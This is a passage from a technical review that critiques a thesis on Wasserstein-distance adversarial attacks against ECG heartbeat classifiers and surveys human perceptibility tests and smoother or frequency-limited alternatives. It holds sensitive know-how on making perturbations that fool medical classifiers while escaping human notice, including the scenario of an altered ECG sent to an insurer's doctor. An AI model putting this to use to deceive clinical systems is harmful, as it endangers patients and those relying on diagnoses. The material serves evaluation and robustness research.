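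This way of choosing the radius guarantees that the L∞ ball around each beat contains the Wasserstein example for that beat. Whenever Wasserstein PGD fools the network, L∞ PGD could have fooled it with the same example. Suppose Wasserstein PGD fools the network on 60 beats out of 100 and L∞ PGD on 50. L∞ PGD has then missed an example within its radius on at least ten beats, which shows that its search is weak. If both searches were perfect, Wasserstein PGD could at best tie, so this comparison could not have shown that Wasserstein distance is the better measure.

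The misses are even more surprising because the radius is the largest norm in the set, so the ball is larger than necessary for most beats. Wu and colleagues' image attacks show how much a better search can matter, even with the same distance and radius. Wang and colleagues could have run a simple check by starting L∞ PGD from each successful Wasserstein example, which would have made its success rate at least equal to the Wasserstein attack's.

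An outside study also shows how strong a norm attack can be on these beats. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) attacked three of the four kinds of network on 71 datasets from the UCR archive, including all three used at Emory. Their general set-up limits L∞ changes to 0.1 on standardised data. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent before any attack, after L∞ PGD and after the penalty attack with L2.

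| Dataset | MLP | FCN | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200 | 84 → 60 → 29 | 89 → 16 → 11 | 88 → 50 → 13 |
| ECG5000 | 93 → 64 → 61 | 94 → 33 → 4 | 94 → 61 → 5 |
| ECGFiveDays | 95 → 46 → 35 | 99 → 2 → 2 | 98 → 4 → 3 |

On ECGFiveDays, ordinary PGD lowered the FCN's accuracy by 97 percentage points and the ResNet's by 94, while Wasserstein PGD never exceeded a 74% success rate. On ECG200, ordinary PGD lowered the FCN's accuracy by 73 points, compared with a peak success rate of 62% for Wasserstein PGD. Ordinary PGD did less well against the MLP and on ECG5000, where Wasserstein PGD reached 100% against the CNN. Tariq and colleagues trained their own networks, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but they make it doubtful that the L∞ baseline at Emory was as strong as it could have been.

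*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a wider problem: researchers often compare attacks by incompatible criteria, such as success at a fixed limit for one and median perturbation size for another. Curves of accuracy against perturbation size give more information. For the two attacks here, one could measure every altered beat in L2, L∞ and W1, then plot success against each measure. An attack that did better on all three curves would have a real advantage in size, whichever distance it was built on.

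### The thesis's 48 experiments

Wessell ran four attacks, using L2, L∞, the Wasserstein distance and the mixed objective, against four networks on three datasets, for a total of 48 experiments. Wessell tried each setting on 100 test beats. To compare perturbation sizes, the thesis uses runs with success rates between 89% and 95% and averages over the beats on which the attack succeeded. The main exception is the MLP on ECG5000, where the L2 and L∞ attacks did so poorly that Wessell compared all the attacks at a success rate of about 70%.

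This is a better design than matching radii because a success rate means the same thing for every attack. The thesis reports L1, L2 and Wasserstein distances, as well as dynamic time warping (DTW) and the Fréchet distance. DTW stretches or compresses time to align two series, then adds up their differences. The Fréchet distance is the largest gap that remains after the best such alignment. Each cell below gives the average for the L2 attack, then for the Wasserstein attack.

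| Dataset, network | Wasserstein | L1 | L2 | DTW | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200, CNN | 0.039 / 0.006 | 0.064 / 0.197 | 0.012 / 0.079 | 4.4 / 12.4 | 0.21 / 0.57 |
| ECG200, FCN | 0.066 / 0.006 | 0.185 / 0.189 | 0.079 / 0.079 | 12.5 / 13.8 | 0.47 / 0.66 |
| ECG200, MLP | 0.026 / 0.005 | 0.044 / 0.120 | 0.005 / 0.028 | 4.0 / 9.3 | 0.21 / 0.42 |
| ECG200, ResNet | 0.043 / 0.005 | 0.088 / 0.117 | 0.023 / 0.027 | 7.1 / 9.1 | 0.37 / 0.42 |
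| ECG5000, CNN | 0.054 / 0.005 | 0.113 / 0.219 | 0.032 / 0.098 | 8.6 / 20.7 | 0.28 / 0.62 |
| ECG5000, FCN | 0.144 / 0.011 | 0.360 / 0.446 | 0.221 / 0.356 | 34.7 / 42.6 | 0.79 / 1.29 |
| ECG5000, MLP | 0.104 / 0.023 | 0.238 / 0.287 | 0.114 / 0.149 | 27.8 / 32.4 | 0.72 / 0.92 |
| ECG5000, ResNet | 0.072 / 0.012 | 0.136 / 0.247 | 0.039 / 0.113 | 14.7 / 26.2 | 0.48 / 0.83 |
| ECGFiveDays, CNN | 0.024 / 0.005 | 0.040 / 0.115 | 0.005 / 0.025 | 3.7 / 12.2 | 0.16 / 0.36 |
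| ECGFiveDays, FCN | 0.087 / 0.007 | 0.128 / 0.183 | 0.042 / 0.070 | 13.4 / 18.8 | 0.32 / 0.66 |
| ECGFiveDays, MLP | 0.022 / 0.005 | 0.036 / 0.115 | 0.003 / 0.026 | 4.1 / 12.6 | 0.21 / 0.43 |
| ECGFiveDays, ResNet | 0.023 / 0.005 | 0.032 / 0.114 | 0.003 / 0.025 | 3.5 / 12.4 | 0.19 / 0.43 |

The Wasserstein attack has the lowest Wasserstein distance of any attack in all 12 pairs of dataset and network. It was designed to minimise this distance, so the result confirms that the optimiser worked but is not evidence in favour of the distance. Its average L1, DTW and Fréchet distances are higher than the L2 attack's in every pair, sometimes more than three times as high. Its average L2 distance is higher in 11 pairs and the same in one.

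The Wasserstein attack doesn't clearly beat the L∞ attack either. It has higher L1 and DTW distances in nine of the 12 pairs, and its Fréchet distance is two to three times as high in all of them.

An attack has an advantage on measures that resemble its own, which partly explains the L2 attack's low L1 distance and the L∞ attack's low Fréchet distance. Wessell also warns that some of these measures may be unrelated to how people see curves. The thesis reports one run per setting, without a measure of spread, so some of the smaller gaps could be noise. Still, these results don't support the hope that attacks built on the Wasserstein distance would make gentler changes.

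### What the columns measure

The thesis doesn't explain how it scaled the distances, but judging by its printed averages, the L1 column must be an average per reading. DTW uses the alignment of two beats with the smallest total difference, so it can't exceed the total L1, which is the difference when time is left unchanged. Yet in the first row, the Wasserstein attack has a DTW of 12.4 and an L1 of 0.197. Multiplying that L1 by 96 readings gives a total of 18.9, which is consistent with the DTW.

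The L2 column appears to be the average squared change. It can't be the root of that average, because the root can never be smaller than the average absolute change, and the L2 column is smaller than the L1 column in every row. It also can't be the L2 norm divided by the number of readings, because in the mixed attack on the ECG5000 FCN with α = 0.75, that would imply spikes at least 64 units high on average, but the Fréchet distance there is only 1.03.

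If the Wasserstein column is also an average per reading, its 0.006 entry is too low for the running-sum formula, because the half-L1 bound requires at least 0.099. Dividing by the number of readings twice would avoid the contradiction but make other rows implausible. For the L2 attack on the ECGFiveDays ResNet, for example, the changes would have to go mostly in one direction and occur, on average, more than 90 readings before the end of a 136-reading beat.

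The value-distribution distance would explain the figures without such a coincidence, because it can never exceed the average change per reading, and the tabulated Wasserstein distance never does in any of the 96 rows of the thesis's tables. It also matches the thesis's illustration of two similar curves, as noted earlier. If the tables use this distance, a low figure means only that the altered beat contains nearly the same set of voltages as the original. In the first row, the Wasserstein attack changed each reading by an average of 0.197, but the sorted readings moved by only 0.006.

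With L1 on the right scale, comparing it with DTW tests the original motivation for the Wasserstein distance. If the Wasserstein attack mostly moved features slightly earlier or later, aligning the two beats in time should remove much of the difference between them. Averaged over the 12 pairs, alignment removes about 24% of L1 for both the Wasserstein and L2 attacks, so there is no sign that the Wasserstein attack relied more on shifts in time.

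### The mixed objective

Wessell considers the mixed objective the most promising, because it often has a lower L1, L2 and DTW than the L2 attack, as well as the second-lowest Wasserstein distance. On the ECG200 ResNet, for example, setting α to 0.75 gave an L1 of 0.047 and a DTW of 4.05, compared with 0.088 and 7.12 for the L2 attack.

Across all 12 pairs, the case is weaker. In seven of them, at least one of the five mixed settings had lower L2, L1 and DTW averages than the L2 attack. In the other five, the L2 attack had lower L1 and DTW averages than every mixed setting. But because five mixed settings are compared with one L2 attack, a mixed setting would come first in about ten of the 12 pairs if all six were equally good and their order were random.

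No single value of α was consistently best. Each of the five settings had the lowest L1 of the mixed attacks in at least one pair, and none had a lower L1 than the L2 attack in more than six pairs. L1 also did not rise or fall steadily with α. Against the ECG200 CNN, the average L1 was 0.080 at α = 0.1, then 0.090, 0.074, 0.120 and 0.097 as α rose to 0.9.

Wessell suggests that a lucky random start may explain why 0.5 looked better than 0.75 for a single beat drawn at several values of α. Random starts should matter less in averages over nearly 100 beats, where the choice of c is a more likely cause of the uneven results. Wessell tried only certain values of c, and a small increase can sometimes take an attack from failing on many beats to succeeding on all of them. With α = 0.75 against the ECGFiveDays MLP, no run had a success rate between 89% and 95%, so the table uses one with 100% success.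 A run above that range makes larger changes than it needs to.

The L2 attack's results suggest that this affects the norms too. In three pairs, the L∞ attack produced a lower L2 average than the L2 attack did. This should rarely happen if the L2 attack is well tuned and the success rates are similar, so some of the mixed objective's wins may be over poorly tuned attacks.

### Success at a lower c

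The Wasserstein attack reached 100% success at a much lower c than the norm attacks did on every dataset. Wessell has "no reasonable explanation" for this but thinks it could help an attacker who lacks the time to search for a good c. The likely explanation is a difference in units, since dividing the distance by ten has the same effect as multiplying c by ten.

For a 96-reading beat, the value-distribution distance is at most about a tenth of the L2 norm, so if the attack used it, the misclassification term would outweigh the distance term even with a small c. An attacker could get the same benefit by dividing the L2 norm by ten.

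The running-sum formula doesn't predict such a gap. If the misclassification term falls linearly, it can fall by at most the length of its gradient per unit of L2. It can fall by at most the largest difference between neighbouring gradient entries per unit of W1, or by the size of the last entry if that is larger. Neither can exceed √2 times the gradient's length, so a running-sum attack would need a c at least 71% as large as the L2 attack's. A much lower c is further evidence that the attack itself, not only the tables, used the value-distribution distance or something on a similar scale.

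The mixed attack shows the same pattern. At a fixed c, its success rate tended to rise with α. If the Wasserstein term is at most a tenth of the L2 term, raising α to 0.9 shrinks the combined distance to less than a fifth of its size in the L2 attack. That should raise the success rate even if the Wasserstein term contributes nothing useful.

Units may also explain why the Wasserstein attack had a higher maximum success rate against the ECG5000 MLP. It reached 90%, while the L2 attack reached about 80% and the L∞ attack about 70%, both at a c of roughly 20, the highest value in the thesis. (An appendix gives 70% for both norms.) With 140 readings, an L2 attack at c = 20 puts no more relative weight on misclassification than a value-distribution attack at c = 1.7. At a high enough c, the distance term hardly matters and all the attacks optimize nearly the same objective, so the gap in maximum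 success rates suggests that the norm attacks needed a higher c or more steps.

The required c also depends on the scale of a network's raw scores, so it doesn't measure how hard the network is to fool. Multiplying all the scores by ten would cut the required c to a tenth without changing any of the network's labels. The MLP needed the highest c on every dataset, so Wessell calls it the hardest to attack and suggests that dropout, which switches off random units during training, may have made it more robust. But on ECG200, the L2 attack needed smaller changes to fool the MLP than to fool any other network, with an average L1 of 0.044 compared with 0.064 to 0.185.

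A small trial on recordings of spoken digits has the same weakness. Wessell trained a CNN that recognised 96.6% of the test clips, then attacked it using L2, the Wasserstein distance and the mixed objective. The best success rate was 69% for L2 and 77% for each of the other two. At the trial's sampling rate, a one-second clip has 6,500 readings, so the value-distribution distance would be at most about 1/80 of the L2 norm. Wessell suspects a scaling problem, because the clips were stored as 16-bit integers, and advises taking the results "with a grain of salt".

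## Do human readers notice these changes less?

The only human test of Wasserstein perturbations on time series appears to be in the Emory thesis, which found no reliable difference between Wasserstein and norm-based perturbations. Wessell showed six medical professionals one heartbeat at a time and asked whether it was natural or computer-generated. They judged 45.8% of the beats altered by the Wasserstein attack to be natural, compared with 40.0% for the L2 attack, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They judged only 51.3% of the real heartbeats to be natural, which left little room for any attack to show an advantage.

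### Six readers and 219 heartbeats

The readers came from Emory University Hospital and had experience with ECGs. Wessell took beats from ECG200 and ECG5000 and attacked three of the four networks. He left out the CNN because it resembles the FCN, and ECGFiveDays because identifying the day a beat comes from has no bearing on security. For each combination of attack, network and dataset, Wessell found the smallest weight c at which the attack succeeded on 90% to 95% of beats (fewer for the MLP on ECG5000), then picked four or five altered beats at random. An online form showed each beat as a plain black line, without the original beside it.

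| Attack | Plots | Judgements | Judged natural | Standard deviation between plots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 30 | 180 | 40.0% | 0.19 |
| L∞ | 29 | 174 | 43.1% | 0.16 |
| Mixed, α = 0.1 | 30 | 180 | 42.2% | 0.17 |
| Mixed, α = 0.25 | 29 | 174 | 44.3% | 0.23 |
| Mixed, α = 0.75 | 30 | 180 | 43.3% | 0.18 |
| Mixed, α = 0.9 | 30 | 180 | 45.0% | 0.17 |
| Wasserstein | 28 | 168 | 45.8% | 0.14 |
| None (real beats) | 13 | 78 | 51.3% | 0.16 |

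The Wasserstein attack has the highest rate of any attack and L2 the lowest. The measured distances would suggest the reverse, since the Wasserstein attack changed the beats more by nearly every other measure. If the ranking were real, it would be evidence that those measures poorly predict what people see.

### How much the gap could mean

Wessell ran t-tests on many pairs of attacks, and none showed a significant difference. The thesis gives a "confidence level" of 0.2 that the L2 and Wasserstein results differ, and 0.29 for L2 and the mixed objective with α = 0.9. These are evidently p-values, since recomputing the tests from the table, with each plot as one observation, gives 0.19 and 0.29. A p-value of 0.19 means that if the L2 and Wasserstein attacks were equally noticeable, a gap at least this large would appear in about one study in five. This is weak evidence of a difference, but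 stronger than "20% confidence" suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 3 percentage points in favour of L2 to 15 in favour of Wasserstein.

Wessell also notes that readers tended to accept more beats as α rose. The acceptance rates, from pure L2 to pure Wasserstein, were 40.0%, 42.2%, 44.3%, 43.3%, 45.0% and 45.8%. A trend test makes better use of the data than comparing two attacks at a time, but its p-value is still about 0.3.

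The study was too small to settle the matter. Suppose the true rates are 45.8% and 40.0%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs this many independent judgements per attack:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · (0.458 · 0.542 + 0.400 · 0.600) / 0.058² ≈ 1,100

Wessell had 168 judgements for one attack and 180 for the other, which gives about a 20% chance of a significant result. With 28 plots per attack, reaching 1,100 judgements per attack would take about 40 readers. It could take more, because judgements by the same reader or of the same plot may not be independent.

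The thesis claims "statistical evidence for the superiority of one metric over another" in its abstract, but its results chapter more accurately describes the evidence as "limited at best". Even a significant result would have needed a caveat, because the "Wasserstein" attack probably used the value-distribution distance.

### Near chance on real beats

The study also didn't establish that the readers could tell altered beats from real ones at all. Across all seven attacks, they called 43.4% of the altered beats natural, about 8 percentage points below the rate for real beats. With only 78 judgements of real beats, that gap isn't significant either (p is about 0.17).

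The readers also don't seem to have agreed on which plots looked fake. If six readers each had a 43% chance of calling any plot natural, the share who did so would vary between plots by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard deviations in the table are below that for six of the seven attacks. If some plots had looked clearly artificial and others convincing, the spread should have been wider.

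An attack with completely invisible changes would presumably have scored about 51%, the same as the real beats. That is 11 points above L2, but with this many judgements, a difference of that size had only a slightly better than even chance of being statistically significant.

After the study, one of the readers told Wessell that physicians have very little experience with plots of a single heartbeat. Wessell therefore recommends that future studies use longer recordings and show the original next to the altered version, so that readers can grade how much it was changed.

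Longer recordings might not be enough. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists classified 50 ECGs as real or generated by a neural network, and were right 52%, 44% and 44% of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that their network's output is realistic, and they may well be right. But a near-chance score can also mean that the task is too hard for the people doing it, and we can't tell which explanation is correct from the score alone.

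Other studies include checks for this. *Dompteur* (2021), which tests a speech recogniser meant to force attacks into the audible range, had listeners rate a deliberately noisier clip alongside the altered ones. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) gave 35 listeners 30 pairs of clips, nine of them identical, to see how often people hear differences that aren't there. Wessell's 13 real beats served the same purpose as the identical pairs, but the study had no obviously altered beats to match *Dompteur*'s noisier clip.

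### The same clips, three questions

In tests of audio attacks, listeners' answers depend heavily on what they are asked. Some of these attacks rely on psychoacoustic masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. The attacker computes how loud the perturbation can be at each frequency before a listener would hear it, and penalises anything louder.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, compared such an attack with an earlier one that limits the L∞ norm. They recruited 80 online listeners, assigned each to one of three tasks, and excluded three who failed questions with obvious answers.

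| Task | Unaltered audio | Masking attack | L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear one clip: does it contain noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Hear two clips: which is the original? (correct) | 50% expected by guessing | 66% | 82% |
| Hear two clips: are they identical? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

When listeners heard each clip alone, clips altered by the masking attack passed as unaltered almost as often as clean ones did, and the difference was not significant. When listeners could compare the altered clip with the original, they picked out the original two times in three. A result like Wessell's, where readers saw each beat alone, therefore doesn't show that readers would miss the changes if they could compare each beat with the original.

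The table also shows that judging clips one at a time can reveal a large improvement. Masking cut the share of clips that seemed noisy by 43 percentage points. But listeners know what clean speech sounds like, while Wessell's readers were not familiar with single beats in that way.

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) found mixed results in a smaller study, *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*. They asked 25 colleagues and friends to judge speech altered by a masking attack or an L2 attack. The listeners called 36% of the masked clips clean, compared with 14% of the L2 clips and 82% of the originals. They judged 44% of the masked clips identical to the original, but none of the L2 clips. Yet when they had to say which of two clips was the original, they were right 80% of the time for both attacks. Each figure is based on two clips per listener,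 so some of the inconsistency may be noise. Both attacks may also have left enough trace for listeners to detect when they knew that one clip was altered.

The masked perturbations were much louder than the L2 ones. On average, the speech was only 7 decibels louder than the perturbation in the masking attack, compared with 23 decibels in the L2 attack. Listeners still ranked the masked clips higher for quality. The case for Wasserstein distance depends on results like this, where people notice a change less even though it is larger by a norm. However, the masking attack used a detailed model of human hearing, and the earth mover's distance is not based on a comparable model of vision.

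Wessell's trial on spoken digits can't add to this because it didn't include a listening test. In the thesis, Wessell prints some waveforms and says that much of the noise was in the background, but admits that this is hard to tell from the images. The running-sum distance may not suit these clips. At their sampling rate, the fastest oscillation they can hold is 3,250 hertz. Among oscillations of a given amplitude, the distance counts that one as the smallest, but human hearing is most sensitive around that frequency.

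### Heartbeats side by side

Comparisons have also given much clearer results than single judgements for ECGs. In Han and colleagues' paired test, both specialists spotted ordinary PGD far more often than the smoothed attack, on which they scored 65% and 59%. The difference between the attacks was also far larger than anything in Wessell's table, so the paired design can't be the only reason the results were clearer.

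Chen and colleagues ran a larger comparison with 57 online workers who had no medical training. Each trial showed an original recording and two altered versions, and the worker chose the version closer to the original. One version came from an L2 attack and the other from an attack that penalises abrupt jumps in the perturbation. Five workers judged each of 600 sets, and they chose the smoother version in 81% of the sets.

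That figure counts majority decisions rather than individual votes. The paper also reports how many sets each version won by at least four votes to one, which implies that the smoother version received between 64% and 78% of individual votes. This is still a clear preference, and a z-test gives a p-value below 0.0001. However, the distance measure may not fully explain the preference. Both attacks ran with the same settings even though their distances have different units, so one attack may have pushed its examples further past the point of misclassification than the other.

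*TSFool* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2022), the study closest to Wessell's in its material, used heartbeats from ECG200. Its attack tries to keep an altered beat close to the typical shape of its own class. The researchers plotted beats altered by TSFool and by PGD against a cluster of real beats from the original class, and asked 65 volunteers which fitted better. Over seven questions, TSFool's beats received 87% of the votes and PGD's 10%. The perturbations were again unequal in size, with PGD's on average about twice as large on this dataset.

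In a second test, the volunteers compared each altered beat with two clusters and said whether it fitted its true class or the class the network had wrongly assigned. The true class got 57% of the votes and the wrong class 36%, but the votes for the true class ranged from 13 out of 65 on one beat to 55 on two others. With this much variation, the reliability of the overall percentages depends more on the number of beats than on the number of volunteers, and the test used only seven beats.

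These volunteers had no particular expertise, but they agreed strongly about single heartbeats once they had a reference to compare them with. This suggests that the lack of a reference was at least as much of a problem in the Emory study as the unfamiliar format.

The two designs also test different things. Judging one plot alone is closer to a real attack, because an insurer's doctor who receives an altered ECG won't have the original. Qin and colleagues call their single-clip task the most representative of the three for this reason. But comparing versions of the same beat directly tests the claim that the Wasserstein distance follows human perception of similarity better than norms do, and it doesn't depend on the reader's idea of what a natural heartbeat looks like.

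### Asking for a diagnosis

A third method is to have experts do their normal work on altered data and see whether their results change. Chen and colleagues did this with 12 recordings and three altered versions of each. The cardiologists' diagnoses never changed, whether the attack used L2, smoothness or both. The online workers had a clear preference among these attacks, so the diagnostic task did not reveal a difference that untrained people could see.

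The transcription task in Ettenhofer and colleagues' study also gave no way to rank measures of perturbation size, because listeners wrote down the original sentence correctly for every version of the audio, including those that almost nobody called clean.

Chen and colleagues think the cardiologists were unaffected because they relied on the intervals between peaks, while most of the changes fell in the valleys. A single beat has no such intervals, so a doctor diagnosing one from ECG200 would have to rely on its shape. Small changes might therefore matter more for ECG200, but Wessell didn't ask the readers for a diagnosis.

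### Human tests since 2023

Nobody appears to have published another human test of Wasserstein perturbations, on signals or images, since the thesis. Recent studies of altered images still limit the changes by a norm, though some have better designs. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people first saw one clean and one heavily altered image, so they knew what to look for. They then judged images one at a time, some unaltered and others perturbed at one of four strengths. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers made 780 judgements of paired face photographs at each of three strengths, and did no better than chance at the weakest. Testing several strengths shows the strength at which people begin to notice a change, which a single success rate can't show.

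One of these studies supports the criticism of norms, but not the proposed replacement. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people looked at 40 images altered by four attacks with the same L∞ limit, and picked the 20 that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others. Evidently, attacks with the same L∞ limit can differ greatly in how visible their changes are.

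Researchers can also test a distance without building an attack on it. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) used 18,000 pairs of original and altered music clips, made with six kinds of perturbation at various strengths. At least five of 200 volunteers rated each pair for similarity. Existing measures matched the ratings so poorly that the researchers trained a new model. Because this method tests every measure on the same clips, differences in how well each attack is tuned can't distort the comparison, as they may have in the Emory and smoothness studies.

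## Do smoothness, time warping or frequency limits hide changes better?

Among the alternatives to the earth mover's distance, smoothness has the best evidence that people overlook the changes it favours. The earth mover's distance ranks changes in nearly the opposite order to smoothness. No study appears to have compared it directly with smoothness, frequency limits or any other alternative. Wessell's thesis comes closest, as it reports the dynamic time warping (DTW) distance of its altered heartbeats, but none of its attacks used DTW to keep changes small.

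### Penalising roughness

Attacks borrowed from images leave "sawtooth and spikes" on time series, according to Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2022), in *Smooth perturbations for time series adversarial attacks*. Their remedy adds a penalty called the fused lasso to the attack's objective:

|δ₂ − δ₁| + |δ₃ − δ₂| + … + |δₙ − δₙ₋₁|

This is the total height of all the ups and downs in the perturbation. Raising the whole beat by 0.1 adds nothing, and a single step adds its height once.

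The penalty is the L1 norm of the differences between successive changes, while W1 is the L1 norm of their running sums. Because differencing undoes summing, changes that score low on one measure tend to score high on the other. In a 96-reading beat, alternately raising and lowering the readings by 0.1 gives a penalty of 19.0 and a W1 of 4.8. Raising the first half by 0.1 and lowering the second half by 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.2 and a W1 of 230.4. For a sine wave with amplitude 0.1 and f cycles per beat, the penalty is about 0.4f and W1 is about 147/f.

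The longer version of this work, *Time series adversarial attacks* (Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, 2023), tests the smooth attack against a convolutional network on all 128 datasets in the UCR archive. The attack succeeded about as often as the basic iterative method (BIM), a close relative of PGD, and its changes had a smaller L2 norm on most datasets. Removing the smoothness penalty made the attack succeed more often on almost every dataset.

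There is less evidence on visibility. Pialla and colleagues plotted one series that every attack had caused the classifier to misclassify. The smooth perturbation had the largest L2 norm, yet it was the only one they could not see in the altered curve. This is weak evidence because it comes from one series, judged by the people who built the attack. But it agrees with tests on ECGs by Chen and colleagues and by Han and colleagues, in which smoother changes also did better.

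A smooth change can still alter a series' true class. To check for this, Pialla and colleagues gave each altered series the class of its nearest unaltered neighbour, as measured by DTW. On most of the roughly 20 datasets, the majority of altered series kept their class. On three, all the altered series were assigned to a single class. Pialla and colleagues conclude that the true class had changed on those three datasets. However, the nearest-neighbour check may have failed instead, since small smooth changes are unlikely to move every series into the same class.

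### Ignoring changes in timing

DTW can assign a small distance to a large change in timing. If a peak has a flat stretch on either side, moving it any distance along them gives a DTW of zero, because the alignment can stretch one flat part and compress the other. Widening a peak from 1, 3, 1 to 1, 3, 3, 3, 1 also gives zero. Doctors use the width of the heart's main wave and the gaps between waves in diagnosis, so DTW without limits can miss a medically important change. Many programs cap how far the alignment may move a reading, so that long delays increase the distance again.

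TSFool, the attack that volunteers judged in an earlier test, comes from Wang and colleagues in Hong Kong and Shanghai. They credit Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa with theoretical and experimental evidence that DTW suits the study of robustness in time series better than Euclidean distance, but that evidence is about networks, not what people see. In the Emory thesis, the Wasserstein attack had a higher DTW than the L2 attack in all 12 comparisons, so the thesis doesn't support using the earth mover's distance in place of DTW.

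### Limiting low frequencies

Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations*, take the opposite view from Pialla and colleagues. They argue that people notice slow components, such as a shift in level, and mistake fast oscillation for noise. Their attack, SFAttack, uses the discrete cosine transform to split the perturbation into waves and removes the slowest quarter. It also concentrates the change on a shapelet, the stretch of a series that best separates one class from the others. Fast oscillation therefore counts as a small change, as it does under W1, but only in one part of the signal.

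Among seven attacks tested on three datasets (heartbeats, gestures and speech sounds) and three classifiers, SFAttack had the lowest L2, DTW and low-frequency content in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. It had the highest success rate in six. The table shows the heartbeat results for one classifier, a temporal convolutional network.

| Attack | Success rate | L2 | DTW | Low-frequency part |
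|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.6% | 13.28 | 194.3 | 4.10 |
| Penalty attack | 81.8% | 15.67 | 201.5 | 5.49 |
| Pialla and colleagues' smooth attack | 80.4% | 14.25 | 209.6 | 5.02 |
| SFAttack | 83.5% | 10.34 | 150.5 | 2.27 |

In a separate test on the heartbeats with another classifier, the frequency filter reduced the low-frequency part from 5.39 to 2.41 but hardly affected the success rate, which was 82.5% without the filter and 82.6% with it. Choosing a random stretch instead of the shapelet raised L2 from 13.25 to 15.28.

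None of this shows that people overlook the changes. Gu and colleagues claim that they do, but support this with an argument and a plotted example rather than a test with readers. The research that inspired their filter is about images, where small changes are harder to see than on a curve.

Their figures also don't fit the claim well. If the L2 and low-frequency columns use the same scale, the slow part makes up only about 3% to 15% of the squared norm in the six older attacks. Random noise would have about 25% of its squared norm in the slowest quarter of frequencies. If the low-frequency column covers that quarter, the older attacks already made mostly fast changes, so it's odd to blame their visibility on the slow part.

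On the heartbeats, the L2 norm of the fast gradient sign method's perturbations is 15.82, 17.91 and 17.45 for the three classifiers. These differences are puzzling because the method changes every reading by the same amount, so the norm should barely depend on the network.

The table is also a poor test of smooth changes against rough ones. A strong smoothness penalty should push a perturbation towards low frequencies, but the smooth attack had the largest low-frequency part in only one of the nine combinations. The penalty may have been too weak to smooth the perturbations much.

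### One shift and one jitter

Two changes to the earlier signal show how much the measures differ. The signal has 96 readings and is flat except for a narrow peak of 1, 3, 1 in the middle. The first change moves the peak one reading later. The second alternately raises and lowers every reading by 0.1, an amount chosen so that both changes have nearly the same W1. DTW here sums absolute differences, with no limit on how far apart in time the matched readings can be. The low-frequency part is the L2 norm of the perturbation's components in the lowest quarter of frequencies.

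| Measure | Peak moves by 1 reading | Jitter of 0.1 | Larger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | About equal |
| L2 | 3.16 | 0.98 | Shift |
| DTW | 0 | 9.6 | Jitter |
| Smoothness penalty | 8.0 | 19.0 | Jitter |
| Low-frequency part | 1.04 | 0.05 | Shift |

DTW can't reduce the jitter at all, because every altered reading is at least 0.1 away from every value in the original signal.

Pialla and colleagues also propose measuring the roughness of the whole curve instead of the perturbation. They define roughness as the average squared second difference, where the second difference at each reading measures how sharply the curve bends there. Moving the peak leaves roughness unchanged because the altered curve has the same bends in a different place. The jitter increases roughness by about 60% if it lowers the tip of the peak, or about 90% if it raises the tip.

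On a large plot, a reader would probably see the fuzz on the flat line at once and miss the one-reading delay. The fuzz is also the larger change under DTW and both smoothness measures. The delay is larger under L2 and the low-frequency part, and the two changes are equal under W1. But the example favours smoothness, because jitter is hardest to hide on a flat background.

### Which frequencies do people see?

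Pialla and colleagues describe a sawtooth and Gu and colleagues a square wave, but both mean much the same artefact, the jumps between two levels that sign-based attacks leave. A regular square wave has about 81% of its squared norm in its slowest component, which produces the plateaus, while the faster components sharpen the corners. Either the slow component or the faster ones could reveal the attack.

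Researchers could settle this by showing people the smooth, slow component alone and the fast components alone, both with the same L2 norm. Neither group did this. Han and colleagues' result supports Pialla and colleagues, because averaging over neighbouring readings removes sharp corners but leaves slow waves mostly intact. The 2026 paper on *GENADA*, an attack that trains a second network to produce perturbations, also describes the visible artefacts of standard attacks as high-frequency. GENADA's perturbations look smoother than those of an iterated gradient attack in some cases and more obvious in others.

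Which limit hides changes better probably depends on how large the plot is. If ECG200 has 125 readings a second, one beat lasts about 0.77 seconds. Standard ECG paper runs at 25 millimetres a second, so the beat is 19 millimetres wide and successive readings are 0.2 millimetres apart. Jitter of small height would blur into a slightly thicker line. If the same beat fills a plot 120 millimetres wide, the readings are 1.25 millimetres apart and the jitter becomes a visible zigzag. A slow wave of the same height stays visible on the paper, although readers used to a drifting baseline may ignore it.

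People may also dismiss a change they notice if it looks like familiar noise. At that sampling rate, the fastest jitter has a frequency of 62.5 hertz, close to the hum that mains electricity can leave on a recording, so a cardiologist might notice it and blame the equipment.

W1's frequency weighting therefore makes most sense for long recordings in which many readings share each millimetre of the plot, and least sense for the single enlarged beats that the Emory researchers studied.

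### Where the change falls

Frequency may matter less than the part of the signal that the attacker changes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, examined an attack that could change any reading by up to 0.1. Where the original series ranged from 0 to 1, its trend roughly survived. On another stretch, the altered series stayed between −0.1 and 0.1 but was plainly different from the original, with more than five times its local variation at almost every reading. They therefore scale the limit to the signal's own variation:

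allowed change at reading t = ε · σₜ / σₘₐₓ

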